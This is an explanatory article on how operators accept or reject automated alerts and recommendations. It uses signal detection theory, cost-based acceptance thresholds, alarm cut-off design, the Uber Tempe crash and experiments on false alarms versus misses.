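# Explanations and the acceptance or rejection of automated recommendations in safety-critical and other work

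## The operator's choice to accept or reject an automated output

In many jobs, people now get advice from software. It warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft are getting too close, marks suspicious patches on scans for radiologists, and scores loan applicants for banks. In these jobs a person, the operator, still makes the decision. The system's output may be an alert, a diagnosis or a recommended action, and the operator can accept or reject it. Some outputs are incorrect, and operators cannot always tell which, so they sometimes accept incorrect outputs and reject correct ones. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined both mistakes for decades in cockpits and control rooms. Computer scientists took up the problem again as AI advice became common, and much of their work tests whether operators choose better when the system also explains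 its output.

### Four results of one choice

A short-term conflict alert warns an air traffic controller when two aircraft seem about to break the minimum spacing, and is one of the last barriers against a mid-air collision. The software projects flight paths forward using radar and the position signals that aircraft broadcast. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes real alerts from West African upper airspace. In one correct alert, an aircraft was flying level at about 21,000 feet while another climbed through 20,600 feet less than five nautical miles away. Another alert was a false alarm, meaning that the system signalled an event that was not there. A single descending aircraft appeared twice on the display, once from radar and once from its own broadcast, and the software treated the two labels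 as two aircraft with no distance between them.

The controller hears an alert both times and does not yet know which sort it is. Four things can happen:

- The controller accepts a correct alert and moves the aircraft apart.
- The controller rejects a correct alert, and the aircraft keep closing.
- The controller accepts a false alarm and steers an aircraft away from traffic that does not exist.
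- The controller rejects a false alarm and carries on.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) call accepting a correct output "correct adherence" and rejecting one "wrong overriding". Accepting an incorrect output is "wrong adherence", and rejecting one is "correct overriding". The more common terms cover only the two mistakes, with "over-reliance" for accepting an incorrect output and "under-reliance" for rejecting a correct one.

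The system's own errors are separate from the operator's choice. The system can raise false alarms, and it can also miss an event by staying silent when the event is present. Silence counts as an output because a controller reads it as "no conflict" and can accept or reject that conclusion.

| Real situation | System | Operator goes along | Operator goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Alert (correct) | Right decision | Under-reliance |
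| No conflict | Alert (false alarm) | Over-reliance | Right decision |
| Conflict | Silence (miss) | Over-reliance | Right decision |
| No conflict | Silence (correct) | Right decision | Under-reliance |

A false alarm or a miss leads to a wrong decision only if the operator accepts it, and even a system that never errs can lead to a wrong decision if the operator overrules it.

### Misuse and disuse

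The older names for the two mistakes come from Parasuraman and Riley, who published *Humans and Automation* in 1997. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor badly or to make biased decisions. Disuse was the neglect or underutilisation of automation, and they named alarms that go off falsely as a common cause. (They also had a word for designers and managers who automate a job without due regard for the people left doing it: abuse. It can encourage both misuse and disuse.)

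Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that operators often rely on automation when they should not and reject it when it would help. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each error in *Trust in Automation*. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

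Both cases concern how people treat a whole machine over a day or over years, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance, as defined above, concern one output at a time. The two ways of counting can give very different results. Three controllers reviewed the 315 conflict alerts that the West African system had produced in eleven months and judged 313 of them false. Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers, and seven said they inhibited these alarms because there were so many, which is disuse in the 1997 sense. Yet a controller who ignored all 315 alerts would have been right 313 times and under-relied twice.

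Complacency is checking a system less than its record justifies, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias is using the output as a shortcut instead of weighing other evidence, as when a doctor drops a correct diagnosis because the software gives a different one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) list both among the reasons people over-rely on automation, and contrast them with algorithm aversion, the inclination to regard a system's advice as inferior. None of these habits is itself an error, since a complacent operator will still decide correctly if the system happens to be correct.

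### Discrimination and bias towards acceptance

The number of right decisions is little evidence of how an operator reached them. A controller who ignores all 315 alerts is right more than 99% of the time without distinguishing correct alerts from false ones.

In a smaller example, adapted from Schoeffer and colleagues, a system gives ten outputs, of which seven are correct. Anna accepts three correct outputs and rejects the other seven, of which four are correct and three are incorrect. Ben accepts nine outputs, six correct and three incorrect, and rejects one correct output. Each makes six right decisions out of ten, but Anna rejects all the incorrect outputs and Ben rejects none of them.

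Anna and Ben differ in discrimination, which is how well an operator tells correct outputs from incorrect ones, and in bias towards acceptance, which is the tendency to accept outputs whether or not they are correct. Anna has good discrimination but a strong bias against accepting outputs. Ben is strongly biased towards accepting them and has no useful ability to tell which are correct. Advice to "trust the system more" would help Anna but not Ben.

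Researchers often measure the two with a pair of numbers from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. Let *H* be the share of correct outputs that the operator accepts and *F* the share of incorrect outputs that the operator accepts. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

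d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

d′ measures the gap between how readily the operator accepts correct outputs and how readily they accept incorrect ones. At zero, the operator accepts both equally often. c measures the operator's overall leaning, with negative values indicating a tendency to accept and positive values a tendency to reject. Someone who accepts 84% of correct outputs and 16% of incorrect ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A colleague who accepts 98% and 50% also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of about −1. The two distinguish correct from incorrect outputs about equally well, but the colleague accepts outputs more readily. The sign of c depends on what counts as the signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the faulty output as the signal, which reverses the signs.

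The distinction matters most when somebody changes the system and accuracy goes up. For an operator with no discrimination at all, Schoeffer and colleagues show that expected accuracy is

A × S + (1 − A) × (1 − S),

where *A* is the share of outputs the operator accepts and *S* is the share that are correct. With a 70% correct system, accepting half the outputs gives 50% right decisions, accepting 70% gives 58%, and accepting everything gives 70%. So any change that merely makes people say yes more often will raise accuracy, provided the system beats chance, and nobody needs to have become better at spotting errors.

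An operator's accuracy also can't be inferred from the acceptance rate alone. An operator who accepts 70% of the outputs of a system that is 70% correct can be right in anywhere from 40% to 100% of cases. At the low end, out of every ten outputs, the operator accepts all three incorrect ones and rejects three of the seven correct ones. Schoeffer and colleagues sometimes use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to mean an acceptance rate above or below the system's accuracy. By that definition, the operator who is 40% right relies on the system to the proper degree, despite making six errors in ten decisions.

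They also show mathematically that an operator can reject too many outputs. If a system is 90% correct, an operator who accepts fewer than 80% of its outputs must do worse than the system alone, however good the operator is at spotting errors, because too many of the rejected outputs were correct.

### How experiments measure the two errors

In most recent experiments, participants judge a case alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this order at least once. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) presents two measures that depend on it. The first is how often participants switch to correct advice when their initial judgment was wrong. The second is how often they keep a correct initial judgment when the advice is wrong. A perfect operator would score 100% on both. A low score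 on the first suggests under-reliance, and a low score on the second suggests over-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues asked online participants to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, which the experimenters chose so that half of the advice was incorrect. The 100 participants who saw advice without explanations switched to correct advice 30% of the time after an initial mistake, and kept their correct judgments against wrong advice 72% of the time. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as to correct advice. The paper takes the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous, because people who seldom change their minds will keep most of their correct judgments whatever the quality of the advice.

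The same check on a much larger body of data gives a slightly better result. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, on tasks from skin cancer to fake news. People switched to opposing advice in 34% of cases where the advice was right and they were wrong, and in 20% of cases where the advice was wrong and they were right. They could tell good advice from bad somewhat, but they tended strongly to keep their first answer. The comparison is rough because people who begin wrong are probably facing harder cases than people who begin right.

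Both shares leave out every case in which operator and system agree from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because, when the first judgment, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the system or on themselves. This reasoning is sound, but people and AI disagreed in only about a third of cases in the ten datasets, so most cases are excluded. Some of these are important. If a doctor and the software both overlook a tumour, the doctor might have looked again without the software's reassurance, and neither share measures that effect. Older measures count this case as over-reliance, but they would do so even if the doctor had ignored the software.

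These numbers are also hard to apply to working life because the experiments ask participants for a judgment before showing them the advice. A controller does not write down a judgment about two aircraft before the alert sounds. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in much real work, operators receive the task and the advice together, and that people who have already committed to an answer may anchor on it. If so, the experiments make operators look more stubborn than they are. Participants were also novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The studies did not agree on measures either, with 13 reporting over-reliance as such and only eight reporting under-reliance.

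In research on AI advice, "reliance" means following the system's output or, more loosely, the choice to follow or override it. It differs from trust, which is an attitude, because a person can distrust a system and still do what it recommends. Human-factors papers on alarms use the word more narrowly. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 paper, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the system signals an event, from reliance, which is carrying on as if all is well when the system is silent. In what follows, "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" have the wide sense, covering any output, and the narrow human-factors sense is called "reliance on silence".

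### What makes work safety-critical

Work is safety-critical when a wrong decision can directly kill or injure people or cause major damage. Examples include air traffic control, flying, much of medicine and running a chemical plant. Sorting hotel reviews is not safety-critical, and neither is deciding on bank loans, because a loan decision can seriously harm someone's life but does not directly injure anyone.

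Operators in safety-critical work should not always reject an output when in doubt, because rejecting it can be the more dangerous error. If an air traffic controller rejects a correct conflict alert, the result may be a collision, while accepting a false one usually leads only to an unnecessary turn, so doubt is a reason to accept the alert. In medicine, the safer choice can differ within a single clinic. A doctor can miss a cancer by rejecting a correct report of a tumour or by accepting an incorrect report of healthy tissue. The harm to the patient is the same, but the first error is under-reliance and the second is over-reliance.

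Errors in serious work can do great harm, but whether it is worse to wrongly accept an output or wrongly reject it depends on what the output says and the consequences of each error. Those consequences determine the acceptance threshold, which is the probability of an output being correct above which accepting it does less harm on average than rejecting it.

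## The costs of false alarms and misses, and when to accept an output

### The acceptance threshold

An operator who cannot tell for certain whether an output is correct can still compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the output is correct. Let *A* now stand for the loss from accepting an incorrect output and *R* for the loss from rejecting a correct one, and suppose that right decisions cost nothing. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it costs (1 − *p*)*A*. Rejecting is a mistake with probability *p*, so on average it costs *pR*. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, which rearranges to

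p > A / (A + R).

If accepting an incorrect output is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the operator should accept any output that is more likely right than wrong. If rejecting a correct output is nine times as bad as accepting an incorrect one, the operator should accept any output with more than a 10% chance of being right, including many that are probably wrong.

For an alert, *A* is the cost of a needless response and *R* is the cost of an unanswered event. For silence, the two costs are reversed, because an operator who accepts an incorrect silence leaves an event unanswered. With the same nine-to-one costs, the operator should accept an alert that is more than 10% likely to be correct, but accept silence only if it is more than 90% likely to be correct. Under both rules, the operator responds whenever the chance of an event is above 10%.

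Pauker and Kassirer derived the same rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, though doctors have not used it widely. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate the rule as treating when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula with *H* in place of *A* and *B* in place of *R*. *B* and *H* are both differences between treating and not treating the same patient, and *A* and *R* should likewise be differences between accepting and rejecting the same output. For example, the loss from ignoring a correct conflict alert is smaller than the loss from a collision, since many conflicts would end harmlessly even if the controller did nothing.

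### Why most alarms for rare events are false

The rule needs a value for *p*. For an alarm, *p* is the share of alarms that are true, known as the positive predictive value. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain that it depends on the hit rate *h* (the share of real events that set off the alarm), the false alarm rate *f* (the share of harmless cases that set it off) and the base rate *b* (how often the event occurs at all). By Bayes' theorem,

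p = bh / [bh + (1 − b)f].

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 cases are real events. A detector catches 99 of them and sounds for 5% of the 99,900 harmless cases, producing 4,995 false alarms. Its d′ is about 4, so it separates events from harmless cases very well. Only 99 of its 5,094 alarms, or about 1.9%, are true, because there are 999 harmless cases for every real event.

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common the condition is. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes HIV blood tests that laboratories used on groups with estimated infection rates from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With the hit and false alarm rates of the example, a positive result would be correct 0.6% of the time in the first group and 94% of the time in the second.

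A second test does not always prevent false alarms. Swets and colleagues also consider screening a company's employees, about three in 1,000 of whom carried the virus. Based on figures from 1991, an employee who tested positive on both the screening test and the more expensive confirmatory test still had only a 13% chance of being infected.

### The same alarm in two workplaces

Suppose two workplaces use the detector with 5,094 alarms. A needless response costs one unit in both, but an unanswered event costs 10 units in the first and 1,000 in the second. The alarm is the only information the operators have.

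| | Unanswered event costs 10 | Unanswered event costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an alarm is true | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Acceptance threshold | 1/11, or 9.1% | 1/1,001, or 0.1% |
| Cost of ignoring every alarm | 99 × 10 = 990 | 99 × 1,000 = 99,000 |
| Cost of obeying every alarm | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Cheaper policy | Reject | Accept |

(The one event that the detector misses costs the same under either policy, so the table leaves it out.)

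The alarm is wrong 98% of the time in both workplaces, but operators should ignore it in the first and obey it in the second. Obeying it is better only when missing an event is worse than about 50 needless responses. Operators in both workplaces should accept the alarm's silence, because only one of the 94,906 silent cases contains an event.

The same calculation applies to the West African conflict alerts. The reviewers judged two of 315 alerts correct, so *p* was about 0.6%. For a controller who knew nothing else, obeying every alert would be worthwhile if leaving a real conflict unanswered did more harm than about 157 needless interventions. That condition is easily met when the possible result is a mid-air collision. Controllers can also look at the display, and *p* is much lower for an alert about two labels on one aircraft than for an alert about two aircraft that are clearly converging.

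### Where to set the alarm

A detector typically computes a score, such as the predicted distance between two aircraft, and sounds an alarm when the score passes a cut-off. The designer chooses the cut-off before the operator has any alarms to judge. Moving it raises or lowers hits and false alarms together. In an illustration from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts on a 5% chance of breast cancer finds 80 of every 100 cancers and sends 20 of every 100 healthy women for further tests. Acting on a 2% chance finds 95 of every 100 cancers but sends 50 of every 100 healthy women for tests they don't need.

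Signal detection theory gives the best cut-off in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is present than if it is absent. If right decisions cost nothing, the system should sound when this ratio exceeds

β* = ((1 − b) / b) × (C_FA / C_M),

where *C_FA* is the cost of a false alarm and *C_M* the cost of a miss. Swets and colleagues credit the general version, which also counts the benefits of right decisions, to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954.

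The system's alarm threshold follows the same rule as the acceptance threshold. Before any evidence, the odds of an event are *b*/(1 − *b*), and the evidence multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. Sounding the alarm is worthwhile if the resulting odds exceed *C_FA*/*C_M*, or equivalently, if the probability of an event exceeds *C_FA*/(*C_FA* + *C_M*). Dividing *C_FA*/*C_M* by the starting odds gives β*, the threshold for the likelihood ratio.

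β* is about 100 in the first workplace, where an unanswered event costs 10, and about 1 in the second, where it costs 1,000. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, the detector in the example sounds at a ratio of roughly 0.26, which is too lenient for either workplace. Raising its cut-off to 100 would leave it with about 80 hits and 83 false alarms. Nearly half its alarms would then be true, far above the 9.1% threshold, so operators in the first workplace should start obeying them. Their total losses, including missed events, would be about 290 units, compared with 1,000 without an alarm. The alarm was useless to them because its cut-off was too low, though the sensor was fine. In the second workplace, the best cut-off would still produce some 2,350 false alarms, and operators should put up with them.

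Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers usually choose a low cut-off because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. But the best cut-off also depends on the base rate, and Parasuraman and Riley blame many false alarms on designers who ignored it when balancing the two errors. These two considerations can conflict, as they do when inspecting aircraft wings for cracks. A missed crack endangers passengers while a false alarm costs money, which favours a low cut-off. But Swets and colleagues point out that cracks are so rare that even fairly high cut-offs can produce more false alarms than anyone can handle.

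Often nobody seems to have done the calculation. Manufacturers set the cut-offs for the HIV tests when the tests were used to screen donated blood, and a false alarm wasted a pint of blood. The cut-offs stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Swets and colleagues compared two of the tests that were about equally accurate. One caught 95% of infections and falsely flagged 17% of uninfected samples, while the other caught 92% and falsely flagged 5%. The researchers found no published reason for either cut-off.

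### Two detectors in series

β* is the best setting for a system that acts alone. In many jobs an operator hears the alarm, looks at other evidence and only then responds. If the operator looks only when the alarm sounds, an event gets a response only when the system detects it and the operator accepts the alarm. The two are detectors in series.

Rejecting every alarm, the best policy in the table for the first workplace, is best only if the operator can learn nothing more about an alarm. An alarm that is 1.9% likely to be true has odds of about 1 to 50. Suppose the operator then sees something on the screen that is 20 times as common with real events as with false alarms. The odds rise to 20 to 50, a probability of about 28%, and the operator should respond.

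Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a human operator and an automated monitor as two monitors of noisy, partly correlated channels. Designers usually pick the cut-off that gives the automated monitor the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair, and that taking the operator's workload into account can improve performance greatly.

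A hypothetical example shows how much workload can matter. Suppose an operator has time to check 1,000 alarms in every 100,000 cases and recognises 95% of the real events among those checked. The original cut-off produces 5,094 alarms, so the operator checks about a fifth of them and finds around 18 of the 100 events. The stricter cut-off produces only 163 alarms, so the operator checks them all and finds about 76 events. The operator finds about four times as many events with the stricter cut-off, even though the system itself misses 20 times as many.

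A lenient alarm cut-off is better when the operator has time to spare and can dismiss a false alarm at a glance, because a second look can correct a false alarm but cannot recover an event that never set off the alarm. Wickens and Colcombe cite Sorkin and Woods for the finding that an operator and an alarm together may outperform the unaided human only when the false alarm rate is relatively low. This finding makes most sense if the operators are already busy.

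A second detector also helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) compared theory with results from two image-recognition datasets. Combining human and machine judgments improved accuracy by 4.2% when their errors were weakly correlated. Above a critical level of correlation, the gain was 0.3%, which was not statistically significant.

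People can make this worse by treating the system's output as fresh evidence when it rests on information they already have. For example, a controller who confirms an alert using the same faulty radar track that triggered it has learned less than it seems. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this mistake mathematically and shows that when the person's and the AI's information overlaps severely, the pair never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, however capable the AI is. A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would always add something.

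### The braking delay in Uber's test car

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car's designers had accepted a greater risk of failing to brake in order to reduce false alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the design in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

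Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. It then suppressed braking for one second, during which it could verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

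The sensors first detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but suppression then delayed its response by one second. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour.

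By the time the software recognised the emergency, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits. The delay and the rule against braking only to soften a crash removed a chance to slow the impact, but the earlier failure to predict her path had already contributed much to the crash. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators.

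Uber had some reason to fear needless braking. Other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, and braking hard for no reason makes such crashes more likely. But its design relied on the operator to catch what the system missed, which made misses seem less serious. The operator had to spot the emergency without an alert, on a route she had completed 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. The harm from misses depended on how often operators would be that attentive, and Uber had done little to make sure that they were.

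The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable on technical grounds in a system under development, where designers expect false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable. Uber later removed both features and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at up to 25 miles per hour instead of 45, so this result is weak evidence of how many false alarms the delay had prevented at the original speeds.

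Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because its radar and the radar in Uber's driving system could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

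### Disputed costs and unknown probabilities

The threshold is easy to calculate, but people can disagree about every number that goes into it. How bad each kind of error is depends partly on a person's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients weigh the harm of a treatment differently from the harm of the disease. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of the complications that would otherwise strike 20% of the sick. If bleeding and complications are equally bad, then under their formula treatment is justified when the probability of disease exceeds 12.5%. For a patient who considers bleeding twice as bad as complications, the threshold is 25%. A doctor who used the 12.5% threshold for that patient would accept too many diagnoses.

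They also warn against counting the same harm twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot. The calculation then includes the chance of that event twice, as the probability of disease and as the harm of leaving it untreated. A different formula avoids the problem if someone notices that it is needed.

The person who chooses the cut-off may not bear the consequences. In Tempe, Uber's testing benefited from a smoother ride, while the danger from missed emergencies fell partly on pedestrians who had no say in the choice. False alarms can also create work for other people. Swets and colleagues observe that a pilot who responds to a wind-shear warning by circling before landing can add to the load on controllers at a busy airport.

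Costs can also build up over time, and a designer who assesses each false alarm separately will miss this. The two-workplace example assigns a cost of one unit to every needless response, but the five-thousandth interruption may do more harm than the first, particularly if operators have begun to respond more slowly to every alarm. According to Swets and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they distracted pilots and controllers so badly.

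Even with agreed costs, operators may apply very different thresholds. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with another imaging method. Some technicians raised almost no false alarms, while others reported cracks in nearly every specimen that had none. Swets and colleagues conclude that nobody was controlling the technicians' thresholds. Accuracy also varied greatly between bases, so a common threshold would have fixed only part of the problem.

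Finally, the operator may have no good estimate of *p*. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) found that users often cannot identify the best setting for an alarm, partly because the information they need is hard to collect. When events are rare, operators learn slowly from experience. If 1.9% of alarms are true and alarms are independent of each other, more than a third of operators will meet no real event in their first 50 alarms. In the workplace where an unanswered event is as bad as 1,000 needless responses, those operators should still respond to the fifty-first alarm, even though their experience suggests that the alarm is worthless.

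## How false alarms and misses change what operators do next

An operator can use the acceptance threshold to decide what to do with a single alarm, but operators also learn from a system's past errors. An operator who has answered fifty false alarms may be slow to answer the next alarm, and one whose system missed a failure may start checking the instruments even when no alarm sounds. Moving an alarm's cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so it matters whether these reactions are separate and which does more damage.

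### Compliance and reliance on silence

The standard account comes from Meyer's 2004 paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. One of its examples is a cockpit warning for carburettor ice, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies with the warning by acting as if there is ice when it comes on, and relies on it by flying on without checking for ice while it is off.

When the warning is on, the pilot needs to know only how often warnings are correct, and false alarms lower that share. When the warning is off, the pilot needs to know only how often silence is correct, and misses lower that share. On this reasoning, false alarms should weaken only compliance with warnings, and misses should weaken only reliance on silence.

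A pilot who complies less with warnings is likely to respond to them late or not at all, while one who relies less on the absence of a warning is likely to keep checking the gauges and do worse at other tasks.

The two shares are not quite independent. Suppose that half of all cases are real events and a detector catches 90% of them. If it sounds in 10% of harmless cases, its silence is correct 90% of the time. If it sounds in 50% of harmless cases, that falls to 83%, because there are fewer correct silences but just as many misses. A rational operator would therefore rely on silence a little less after many false alarms. The effect almost disappears when events are rare, but many laboratory experiments make events common.

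### Tests in simulated flight

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested the prediction in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone through a mission while searching for targets and watching for system failures. When the alarms were less reliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of the failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent.

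The evidence that compliance and reliance were independent was thin, however. Participants in these early experiments typically encountered only two or three of the more common type of error. Looking back at the same data, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) wrote in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that false alarms had appeared to harm both behaviours, but that the measures were too insensitive to establish this. They designed a stronger test and published it in 2007.

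Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Its safe range changed every 30 seconds, and participants had to work out whether the needle had left it. Each participant did 80 trials, and the gauge failed in half of them. One group had no aid and one had a perfect alarm. For the other two groups, the alarm was wrong in 32 of the 80 trials. The errors were all false alarms in one group and all misses in the other, and participants knew which kind to expect.

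| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were true | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Silences that were true | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Participants' d′ for detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to a true alarm | 0.91 (no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

Misses had the effects Meyer's account predicts. Participants whose aid missed failures answered its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid, and they watched the gauge more closely when the aid was silent. False alarms slowed responses to true alarms by more than a second, as predicted, but they also worsened joystick control before any alarm had sounded, which the account does not predict. Participants whose aid gave false alarms could have ignored the gauge until an alarm went off, because nothing had failed when the aid was silent, but apparently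 they kept checking it.

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms did more harm overall than misses. The results clearly support this for the gauge task. On the joystick task, average error was 243 with false alarms and 182 with misses, but with about eight people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found that the false alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance on silence, and that the miss rate affected reliance on silence but not compliance. Dixon and colleagues did not find this separation. Chancey and Handley had 88 participants fly a simulated aircraft with a signalling system that was right 90% of the time in one condition and 60% in another. The system was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others, and the risk was high for some and low for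 others.

The experiment also measured how much participants trusted the system. Trust helped to explain why false alarms reduced compliance, but the evidence favoured trust playing no part in the effect of misses. After a miss, an operator might check the gauges because the lack of an alarm did not mean all was well, without coming to think worse of the system. The result for false alarms does not prove that distrust causes people to ignore alarms, because the experiment did not manipulate trust. Some components of trust were also linked to both behaviours, but only in the high-risk group.

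### Why the experiments disagree

One possible explanation is that an operator who checks a false alarm sees the mistake at once, while a miss may pass unnoticed. People might then decide that the system is generally unreliable and also stop trusting it when it gives no alarm. Wiczorek and colleagues tried to remove this difference in a study where sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. The students saw either a red "threat" cue or a green "no threat" cue before each image, and were told afterwards whether the cue had been correct.

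The accuracy of red cues still affected how participants used green cues, but changing the accuracy of green cues had no detectable effect on compliance with red ones. Participants relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were correct but gave them no detectable weight when only 75% of red cues were correct, although green cues were correct 90% of the time in both conditions. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them less willing to accept that all is well. They also acknowledge that people may pay more attention to alerts, even when both cues are equally visible.

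The number of alarms may explain part of what Dixon and colleagues found. Their false-alarm group heard an alarm in 72 of 80 trials, compared with 40 of 80 for the group with the perfect aid. People who are almost certain to hear an alarm within seconds have good reason to read the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because the false-alarm group took longer to respond to alarms. But people with a perfect alarm had nothing to check, so they could respond faster without reading ahead. If the false-alarm group was preparing for the next alarm, its worse joystick control is weak evidence that it distrusted the aid when it was silent. Preparing for alarms cannot explain the result with the coloured cues, though, because participants in that experiment had no other task to neglect.

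Most of these experiments also vary one kind of error and hold the other fixed, whereas moving an alarm's cut-off changes both. Wickens and Colcombe studied this more realistic change in two experiments with 12 student pilots each. The pilots tracked a target while an alarm warned of conflicts on a traffic display. The simple on-off alarm produced ten false alarms and ten misses in the first experiment, and 16 false alarms and four misses in the second.

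The pilots did better with more false alarms and fewer misses. Their sensitivity in detecting conflicts (d′) rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their average tracking error fell from 274 to 245. They responded more slowly in some conditions, but only by about a second. Wickens and Colcombe admit that they cannot fully explain such a large gain in detection. The two alarms were not quite equally accurate and were tested on different pilots, so the cut-off may not account for all of the improvement. About 70% of the alarms in the second experiment were true, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to systems in which most alarms are false.

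Together, the experiments support Meyer's distinction better for misses than for false alarms. Misses seldom affect how people respond to an alarm. False alarms sometimes make people distrust the system's silence as well as its alarms, but this is not a reason to prefer misses.

### Crying wolf

The best-known danger of false alarms is the cry wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms respond late to a true one or ignore it. Responding late and not responding at all can have very different consequences, but an average response rate does not distinguish between them.

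In the experiment with the difficult gauge, participants accepted 93% of true alarms even when almost half of all alarms were false, compared with 96% when the alarm was perfect. The false alarms mostly made them lose time. Participants also accepted 35% of the false alarms, so over-reliance was a more common error than under-reliance. Those who doubted the alarm could not always tell from the gauge whether it was wrong.

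Slow responses can become missed ones if the operator has a deadline. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports an eye-tracking study of 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. Some had a 60% reliable alarm system whose errors were mostly false alarms, and others had an equally reliable one whose errors were mostly missed failures. When an alert sounded while the pilots were busy inspecting a target, those with the miss-prone system looked at the gauges after about 4 seconds. Those with the false-alarm-prone system took about 16 seconds, then spent several more seconds checking the reading.

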